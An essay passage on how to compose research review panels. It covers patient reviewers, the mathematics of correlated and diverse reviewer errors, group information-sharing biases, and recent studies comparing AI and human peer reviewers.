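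Taking part can also be hard on patients. *Patient involvement in preparing health research peer-reviewed publications or results summaries* (Arnstein, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of patients who helped to write papers, which is more demanding than reviewing them. The patients gained confidence and skills, but some struggled with tiredness, complicated material or the sense that the researchers had more power. The review found no randomised trials. Reading an AI-produced paper every week would soon exhaust people who are already ill, so an editor should probably ask them to review only results that somebody intends to use.

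### Can a language model stand in for a patient?

A model that could answer as a patient could review every paper. In *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that the way developers train such models leads them to misportray these groups and flatten the differences within them.

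The first fault comes from the training text, which rarely identifies its author. A model learns from what outsiders write about blind people, for example, as well as what blind people write about themselves. When someone asks it to answer as a blind person, it may give an outsider's impression. The second fault comes from rewarding a model for predicting likely words, which makes its answers more alike than those of a real group. Both faults would matter in a review. If 18 of 20 patients could manage a weekly clinic visit and two couldn't, a model might give the majority's answer 20 times, and a reviewer would miss the two patients they most need to hear from.

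Giving a language model more information about a person improves its predictions of their responses less than one might expect. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models real people's answers to several hundred questions, then asked the models to predict how each person would respond in 19 new studies. The predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real responses.

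Models have improved a great deal since then, and neither study tested them on reviewing research. A simulated patient may still help with preparation, such as drafting questions for real patients to accept or reject. But it can't provide information that nobody has written down, such as what the clinic's letters said last month or how long the second bus takes.

The studies of real patients have a similar limitation, because people, not AI, did the research under review. The nearest recent example is a Turkish trial of ways to talk to surgical patients about AI, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*. After the researchers finished their main analysis, six members of the public who had had surgery read a plain-language summary of the findings. Their advice led the researchers to stress that a short talk with a nurse had left patients better prepared,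 and that this did not show that AI itself improves care. This was a useful correction, but there was no comparison group to show what another specialist would have suggested.

Researchers could test directly whether patient review changes the results. They could plant faults that matter to patients in AI-produced papers, such as an outcome patients don't care about or a treatment they couldn't keep up, and randomly assign each paper one extra reviewer, either a patient or another specialist. They could then record which faults each reviewer found, whether the editor's decision changed, and whether the revised recommendation worked better when a clinic tried it.

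## Does a mixed group of reviewers judge better than a uniform one?

A cardiologist, a statistician and a patient would each notice different things about the hospital study of heart-failure patients. But review panels have few seats, so including a statistician or a patient usually means having one fewer medical specialist. Whether this improves the panel's judgment depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes and how the panel combines their views.

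### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three reviewers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a paper's main finding holds, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five such reviewers, a majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time.

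In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If that chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, three independent reviewers who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2 per cent of the time.

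Real reviewers are rarely independent, even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who see the same evidence, or learned the same concepts and methods, tend to be right together and wrong together. Suppose 80 per cent of papers are straightforward, and each reviewer judges these correctly 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent contain a misleading result, and each reviewer judges these correctly only 30 per cent of the time. Each reviewer is then right 70 per cent of the time overall, and a majority of three is right only 76 per cent of the time. Even a panel of thousands would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because it would get almost all the straightforward papers right and almost all the misleading ones wrong.

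For average scores, there is a simple way to work out how much shared error costs. Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an error with variance σ². The average of m independent reviewers has an error variance of σ²/m. If the errors of every pair of reviewers have a correlation of r, the average of n reviewers has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

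m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Eight reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent reviewers. A hundred would be equivalent to 3.3, and adding more would barely raise that number because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation between reviewers' errors.

A mixed panel can help by lowering the correlation between reviewers' errors. Suppose the eight reviewers come equally from two fields, their errors are equally large, and the correlation is 0.3 within each field and 0.05 between them. The panel is then equivalent to 8/(1 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.05), or 3.8, independent reviewers. An editor will seldom know the real correlations, because measuring them requires papers whose true quality is already known. Two reviewers may agree because they are both right, so agreement between their scores doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

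### Diversity and accuracy

Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups, has popularised another piece of algebra, the diversity prediction theorem. When several people estimate a number,

(group's average − truth)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and three reviewers estimate the effect at 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The estimates' squared distances from 11 are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. Subtracting 14 from 15 gives the group's squared error of 1. Three like-minded reviewers who estimate 13, 14 and 15 have a similar average individual squared error, 16.7, but their estimates hardly vary, so the group's squared error is 16.

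This equation is true of any set of numbers, so it can't show that diversity is always worth having. If the reviewer who said 12 is replaced by one who says 30, the variance rises from 14 to 98, but the average individual squared error rises from 15 to 147, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 49. A reviewer with a different view improves the group's average only if her own estimate isn't too far wrong.

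In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that people with different tools can outperform people of high ability at both prediction and problem solving. He says the benefit in problem solving comes from combining tools, which can achieve more together than separately. Reviewing a paper is partly problem solving, because one reviewer's valid criticism can be enough even if nobody else thought of it.

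### Three seats and two kinds of error

Suppose a paper contains an error about its subject and a statistical error. A subject expert has a 50 per cent chance of catching the first and a 10 per cent chance of catching the second. A statistician's chances are 10 and 60 per cent. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one catches an error is one minus the chance that all three miss it.

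| Panel | Catches the subject error | Catches the statistical error |
|---|---|---|
| Three subject experts | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Two experts, one statistician | 77.5% | 67.6% |
| One expert, two statisticians | 59.5% | 85.6% |
| Three statisticians | 27.1% | 93.6% |

Replacing one expert with a statistician lowers the chance of catching the subject error by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of catching the statistical error by 40.5. To decide whether to do this, an editor could multiply how common each kind of error is by how much harm it does. The replacement is worthwhile if the result for statistical errors is more than about a quarter of the result for subject errors (10/40.5). Replacing a second expert lowers the chance of catching the subject error by 18 points and raises the chance of catching the statistical error by 18, so it is worthwhile only if the result for statistical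 errors is higher than the result for subject errors.

Replacing one of three subject experts with a statistician gains much and loses little, because the third expert mostly finds errors the other two have already found. This fits Cobo's trial, in which adding a statistician improved medical papers. In a field so technical that each expert caught only 20 per cent of subject errors, the loss would be even smaller. The share of subject errors caught would fall by 6.4 points, because the expert who left would be only slightly better than the statistician at finding them.

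Extra reviewers also raise more false objections. If each has a 10 per cent chance of raising one, three reviewers will raise at least one 27 per cent of the time. The editor therefore has to check the objections, which is usually easier than finding them.

### Hong and Page's theorem

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team chosen at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best performers.

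In one simulation, computer programs searched for the highest value among 2,000 positions arranged in a circle. Each program had three step sizes, chosen from 1 to 20. It looked ahead by each step in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. *The Logic of Diversity* illustrates why a group might do better by imagining the programs taking turns, each starting where the last one stopped. A group of ten randomly chosen programs outperformed a group of the ten that did best alone.

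Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem in support, and Page later wrote that its truth was no more in dispute than 1 + 1 = 2. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gives a counterexample to the theorem as published and shows that an extra assumption repairs it. Thompson then argues that the repaired theorem is trivial because it assumes that no program always finds the answer alone, that all the programs together always do, and that many copies of one program do no better than a single copy.

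Thompson illustrates this with six programs. Fifty drawn at random, allowing repeats, will almost certainly include all six, so together they will find the answer. If someone instead draws 10,000 and keeps the best fifty, those will almost certainly all be copies of the best program, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes every program with a group of copies of one program. An editor choosing three people from a list of a hundred is not in this situation, but an editor who runs the same language model fifty times comes much closer to it.

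Thompson also argues that the random programs in the simulation succeeded because they were random, not because they were diverse. She built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But the measure is a poor one, because it gives the highest possible score to a pair of programs with steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2), although both use the same three steps.

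Thompson's own example suggests that variety did matter. Her ten best programs have only ten different step sizes, while her ten random programs have 19 of the possible 20. When programs take turns, a group gets stuck only at a position that is better than every position its steps can reach. With random values, a position has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than ten others and a 1 in 20 chance of being better than 19 others. The best programs would therefore have about 182 places to get stuck, and the random programs about 100.

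Random values also leave the programs almost no room for expertise, because success at one position does little to predict success at the next. In later simulations where neighbouring positions had similar values, groups of the best performers outperformed diverse ones, though a larger pool of search methods could restore the advantage of diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when.

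An editor can reasonably take from the simulation the habit of asking where the current reviewers would all get stuck. The comparison is limited, because the programs could always detect a higher value, whereas reviewers often can't tell whether a new objection is correct. Neither the simulation nor the theorem gives an editor a reason to choose reviewers at random or to prefer a weaker reviewer for being different. The theorem also has no bearing on reviewers' sex, age or nationality.

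Studies of actual teams find much smaller effects than the simulation might suggest. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all correlated positively with performance on average, but each correlation was below 0.1, so each type of diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlations were more positive for complex or creative tasks, and reviewing research is complex. However, most of these teams weren't reviewing research, and a general measure of diversity wouldn't show whether a team lacked a skill it needed.

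### What groups fail to mention

Even a panel with the right knowledge may not use it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example of this problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Three people are judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of evidence for guilt, and each also knows a different piece of evidence for innocence. Each person sees more evidence for guilt than for innocence, so all three vote to convict. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three pieces of evidence for innocence and two for guilt.

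In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good qualities and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every student read the complete descriptions. In others, each student read about only two of A's good qualities and all four of A's bad ones, but all four of B's good qualities and only one of B's bad ones. Between them, the four students still had the complete descriptions.

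Groups of students chose candidate A 83 per cent of the time when they were fully informed, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Collins reports in *Group deliberation* that groups rarely chose A when the students had only partial information that favoured a worse candidate. Stasser and Titus found that the discussions tended to reinforce the students' distorted first impressions. They suggest this happened because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, and because people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

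Later experiments confirm the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided in this way. Larger groups talked longer, but not necessarily about more of the facts that only one member knew. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing information that all members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

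The hospital study could easily produce a hidden profile. A patient might know that the clinic sends missed-appointment letters to people who are already back on the ward, but not realise that this affects the analysis. The statistician would know that such a mistake could create most of the gap between the two groups, but wouldn't know that the clinic makes it. The panel would miss the problem unless the patient mentioned the letters and the statistician asked how many people had received one. The patient might well say nothing, as some of PCORI's patient reviewers censored themselves.

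Mixed groups may judge better when their members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that groups of strangers solving a murder mystery did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had some unique clues, groups of three did better if at least two members already knew each other. Conference reviewers are often strangers, so a panel whose members have different expertise may need more help sharing it.

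### Agreement within a panel

Discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it may not make different panels agree with each other. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recreated the panels that judge grant applications to the NIH. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the reviewers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers' first scores had an agreement of 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05.

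Separate panels did not move closer together after discussion, as they should have if it had mainly helped reviewers see an application's true quality. Each panel seems to have settled on its own view. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, warn that scores may converge after discussion because people defer to authority or fix on an early opinion. Discussion also barely increased agreement between the paired NeurIPS committees.

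In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated and critiqued applications from the same set of 25. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality in either their scores or their written comments, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. One of the researchers says in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but that reviewers differed in how they did this, so two people could find the same faults and give different scores.

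As the title of Hamilton's article indicates, these reviewers had to separate good applications from great ones, which is harder than rejecting bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of top-scoring ones. Some funders get much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a large European programme, who usually worked in threes, agreed closely both before and after discussion.

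Recruiting reviewers with similar backgrounds would do little to increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed about two-thirds of the 134,991 reviews they collected from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same sex disagreed only about 2 per cent less than evenly mixed groups, and reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15 per cent more than others. Stable habits, such as always scoring harshly, explained only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer read it. Experts may disagree more because they notice more problems, so a panel that agrees isn't necessarily better.

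### Changing a score after seeing others'

Reviewers can influence each other without meeting. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 evaluators scored 97 medical research proposals online. The researchers then showed most of them a made-up range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by an average of 0.73 points, on scales that went up to 8 or 9, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by an average of only 0.46. Nobody in the small control group, who saw only their own scores again, changed a score.

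Some of this difference came from the design, because evaluators who had given very high scores could only be shown lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could only be shown higher ones. Evaluators who had given middling scores could be shown either. Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, they lowered their scores by an average of 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The evidence that reviewers follow each other is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow criticism more than praise.

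Evaluators who saw low scores also looked harder for faults. One cut a score from 5 to 3, explaining that the applicants had not controlled for something that affects gut bacteria. The low scores were invented, but this weakness may well have been real. An editor checking an AI-produced analysis would want reviewers to search that hard without being prompted by false scores. Lane and colleagues worry that when a funder is looking for bold ideas, this habit favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

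### Running a mixed panel

These experiments used human-written work or invented tasks, but the habits they found don't seem specific to such material. The simplest precaution is for reviewers to write their criticisms and scores before they see anyone else's. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people are more likely to mention facts that only they know if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting. Keeping the first scores also lets the editor measure how much the reviewers disagreed, which a single agreed score would hide.

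Each reviewer should also have a question to answer. For the hospital study, the statistician could examine how the system formed the two groups, the cardiologist could judge whether the effect was plausible, and the patient could check whether the paper describes appointments accurately. All three should still read the whole paper. In the example with three seats, the statistician alone would catch 60 per cent of statistical errors, but the panel would catch 67.6 per cent because the two subject experts sometimes notice one that the statistician missed.

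The chair can then begin the meeting with the points that only one person raised. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis of 72 studies, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, found that teams that shared more information performed better. Asking someone to argue against the emerging decision may also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. A reviewer who really disagrees is probably more useful than one playing a part, so the chair should first look for someone who does.

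How the panel combines its members' views matters as much as who they are. Suppose a cardiologist gives a paper 8 out of 10 because the question is important, a patient gives it 8 because the answer would help her, and a statistician gives it 2 because the analysis is invalid. The average is 6, the same as if all three had found the paper passable. But the reviewers judged three different things, and if the statistician is right, the paper doesn't support its finding, however high the other scores are. The panel should therefore check the statistician's objection rather than average the scores.

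Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that simple averages also work against novel proposals, which are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A panel that needs scores could ask every reviewer the same narrow question, such as how likely the main result is to replicate, and average only those answers.

When the panel can't settle an objection, the editor should record it with the decision, along with the check that would resolve it. For example, if the statistician doubts how the hospital counted missed appointments and nobody can get the ward records that week, a later reader who has the records can check the count.

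## Can AI reviewers replace some of the human ones?

An editor who can't find a statistician to be the third reviewer could use an AI reviewer instead, a language model that writes a review or recommends a decision. The model would probably finish within a day and cost less than a dollar. Whether it is a good substitute depends on how its review compares with a person's and whether it finds anything the other two reviewers would miss.

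### One AI review against one human review

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to review drafts before academics submit them to a journal. The specialists had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and they produced 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review's quality as high or very high.

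Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and rapidPeer's guidelines. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one without being told which was which. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

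GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which covers the version of 28 October. In the other two pairs, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and picked the AI review 26 times out of 30.

King and Worthington then checked the reviews' claims about the papers against the manuscripts, using the AI reviews written without web search. They counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI reviewer's claims (5.5 per cent) and 152 in 956 for the human reviewers (15.9 per cent). A human reviewer might complain that a paper lacked a robustness check that was there in section 5. A language model also did this checking, but Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), which covers an earlier version, reports that people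 rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude down.

This is impressive, and the error rates are the most convincing part because they depend least on taste. But nobody counted how many of each paper's real faults the reviews found, and a review can be accurate in every sentence yet miss a mistake that invalidates the paper.

The editors' preference is weaker evidence than it looks. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they couldn't really judge a review's scientific depth, as Heng Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* Their 30 judgements also seem to cover only ten papers. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) collects other complaints, including that most of the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have specialised in the papers' subjects. Erz nevertheless thinks language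 models are excellent at reviewing and uses them on his own drafts. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, but this conflict of interest would, if anything, have favoured the human reviewers.

Other comparisons have had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

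### Do AI judges favour AI reviews?

Language models tend to prefer text written by other language models, which is a problem when one of them is the judge. King and Worthington tested for this by having Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style while keeping their points. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, according to Sina, and AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length.

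These checks rule out a simple preference for AI prose or for long reviews, but not a preference for the points an AI reviewer makes. If GPT-5.5 would have raised the same objections as Claude, it will probably rate Claude's objections as convincing, no matter how a person words the alternatives.

An experiment on creative work illustrates how AI judges can share a blind spot. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), human raters and ten language models scored proposals from teams, some of which had AI help. Both groups found that AI access improved the proposals. The human raters' scores also differed by 0.59 standard deviations depending on when teams had the AI, but the models' scores showed no such difference. The human raters also marked teams down more than the models did for submitting a long list of proposals. If AI judges are similarly tolerant of long lists of objections, an AI reviewer that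 makes thirty objections will do well in contests they judge.

The human editors therefore matter more to King and Worthington's argument than GPT-5.5 does, even though there were few of them. They agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time and 87 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5, so its verdicts weren't obviously specific to AI.

### The trial at AAAI

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) provided a labelled AI review for all 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 conference. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the literature, and it critiqued its own draft before finalising the review. Generating all the reviews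 took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, with credits donated by OpenAI. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

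The comparison isn't entirely fair to the human reviewers. Authors supplied 65 per cent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 per cent of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, this would make the AI reviews look better. That can't fully explain the preference for AI reviews, because committee members shared it, though less strongly. Authors may also have resented the human reviewers, who gave the scores that could get a paper rejected.

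Among committee members, 49 per cent agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14 per cent disagreed. Forty-seven per cent agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, so the AI reviews may have helped authors much more than they influenced decisions.

Journals require authors to answer reviews point by point, but AAAI didn't require this for the AI review. Li found no study of AI reviews that authors had to answer this way. The requirement could considerably change authors' opinions of AI reviews, since a minor objection they can ignore at a conference might take an afternoon to answer at a journal.

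### Experts rate the criticisms one by one

Comparing whole reviews can hide a lot of detail, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split reviews into single criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and, if it mattered at all, whether it came with enough evidence.

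The human criticisms came from the journals' official reviews, and the AI ones came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the supplementary files and code as well as the manuscript. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent on the three judgements combined, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as the best human, and all three beat the lowest-rated human on every measure. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

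The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2, and the human reviewers averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five points will usually drop the weakest, which raises the average quality of the rest. If the scores are roughly the share of criticisms that were good in all three ways, GPT-5.2 made two or three good ones per paper, and a top human reviewer who wrote a review of average length made about four. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the project is based, GPT-5.2's whole review matched or beat the top human's on 48.6 per cent of papers. That is excellent for a year-old model, but it is closer to a draw than to a clear win.

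When choosing a panel, the overlap between reviewers matters more than the averages. One AI reviewer raised 27.1 per cent of the points in a given human review, and a second human raised 25.8 per cent. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. So a single AI reviewer repeats about as much of a human review as a second human would, and also raises some points the humans didn't. But when Kim and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers on a separate measure, two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent and two humans by only 3 per cent, so a second AI reviewer adds much less than the first.

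The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human ones did not share. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, and treating minor issues as serious. An astronomer might know that everyone in the field handles a certain correction the same way and doesn't mention it in papers, while a model might report its absence as a fatal flaw.

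### What a panel of AI reviewers finds

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers on planted errors. He worked with Claude to insert 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then gave the papers to nine configurations of general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models caught nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made the errors harder to catch. The table shows some of the results.

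| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Together, the 11 systems caught 93 errors. The best one caught a much larger share of errors than the human reviewers in the *BMJ* test, who found about three in ten major errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, which beat the paid experts in King and Worthington's study, caught only about half.

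All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Running a general model three times didn't find extra errors, as one would expect from copies of the same reviewer.

The pooled result partly supports using mixed AI panels, since the 11 systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. But if the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors they all missed show that some errors are hard for all of these systems, so an editor could use all 11 and still not catch them.

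Someone also has to read the output. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. False alarms are hard to identify automatically. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges agreed closely on whether a review had caught a planted error (correlations of 0.90 or more), but much less on whether a complaint about an unaltered paper was valid (0.32 to 0.58).

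A second study is much less encouraging about AI panels. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Even their combined reviews missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

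The AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, eight equally good reviewers are equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 independent ones if their errors correlate at about 0.24 to 0.33. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, had similarly found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

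Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8 per cent when they read human ones. The team tried six remedies, such as choosing more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

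### Why both results can be true

Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, so one good reviewer was enough. But much of Wei and colleagues' study concerns scores, where one good reviewer among eight has little influence and shared errors don't cancel out.

A model's score may not even reflect errors that appear in its own review. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered numbers in 60 papers to contradict the rest of the text. AI reviewers often quoted the wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores, and a single wrong number had almost no effect. The same model could therefore do well on a test like Litvak's and badly on one like Wei's.

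That doesn't explain the missing weaknesses, because Wei and colleagues pooled the models' reviews there, as Litvak did. The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. A changed number contradicts something else in the paper. Human reviewers at a machine-learning conference often complain that a paper lacks something, such as a comparison with a rival method, or doubt that the problem is worth solving. These criticisms are closer to the omissions that Litvak's systems couldn't find.

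Some of the human complaints will also have been wrong or trivial. In Kim and colleagues' study, even the best human reviewers scored only 48.2 per cent, so missing 40 per cent of human complaints isn't the same as missing 40 per cent of a paper's faults. Wei and colleagues' main measure also gave the models no credit for valid points that only they had raised.

### Human reviews are becoming more alike

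A panel of three people may already be less varied than it looks. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Ilya Gusev, 2026) used language models to extract the separate problems raised in several hundred thousand reviews and match the ones that recurred in reviews of the same paper. It measured overlap by dividing the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises six problems, another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is one in six, or about 17 per cent.

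At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in 2026 to 21.3 per cent in 2027. Reviews were no shorter, but a third review added 5.46 new problems in 2027, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose at the latest NeurIPS, the latest ICML (another large machine-learning conference) and several journals.

AI use probably explains part of the rise in overlap between reviews. Among the ICLR reviews from 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector had flagged both as AI-written than when it had flagged neither. Having a language model reword old human reviews without changing their content raised overlap by less than one percentage point, so wording doesn't explain most of that gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. The detector also flagged 39.5 per cent of human reviews that a model had only polished,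 so a flag is poor evidence about any one reviewer.

An editor who adds an official AI reviewer to such a panel might be adding its third or fourth, and banning reviewers from using AI may not prevent this. In a randomised trial at ICML in 2026, 22.5 per cent of the responding reviewers who were forbidden to use AI admitted using it anyway, according to Sina. Gusev cites the same trial, in which allowing limited AI use made reviews slightly longer but barely changed scores or decisions. That is reassuring about single decisions, but it doesn't show how many problems the panel failed to raise.

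### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Almost all of this evidence concerns papers written by people. In MLReplicate, an AI reviewer screened 37 machine-learning papers written by AI and passed ten. Human experts then assessed those ten and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their evaluations. The sample is very small and the models were older, so the percentage is weak evidence about today's systems. But the AI reviewer had rejected nearly three-quarters of the papers, so a low acceptance rate evidently doesn't prove that a filter is removing the right ones.

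At Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors and also reviewed the papers, under human oversight. *Research Analysis*, an online analysis of what appear to be the conference's scores, reports that the three AI reviewers gave average scores of 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale. For 49 per cent of papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart.

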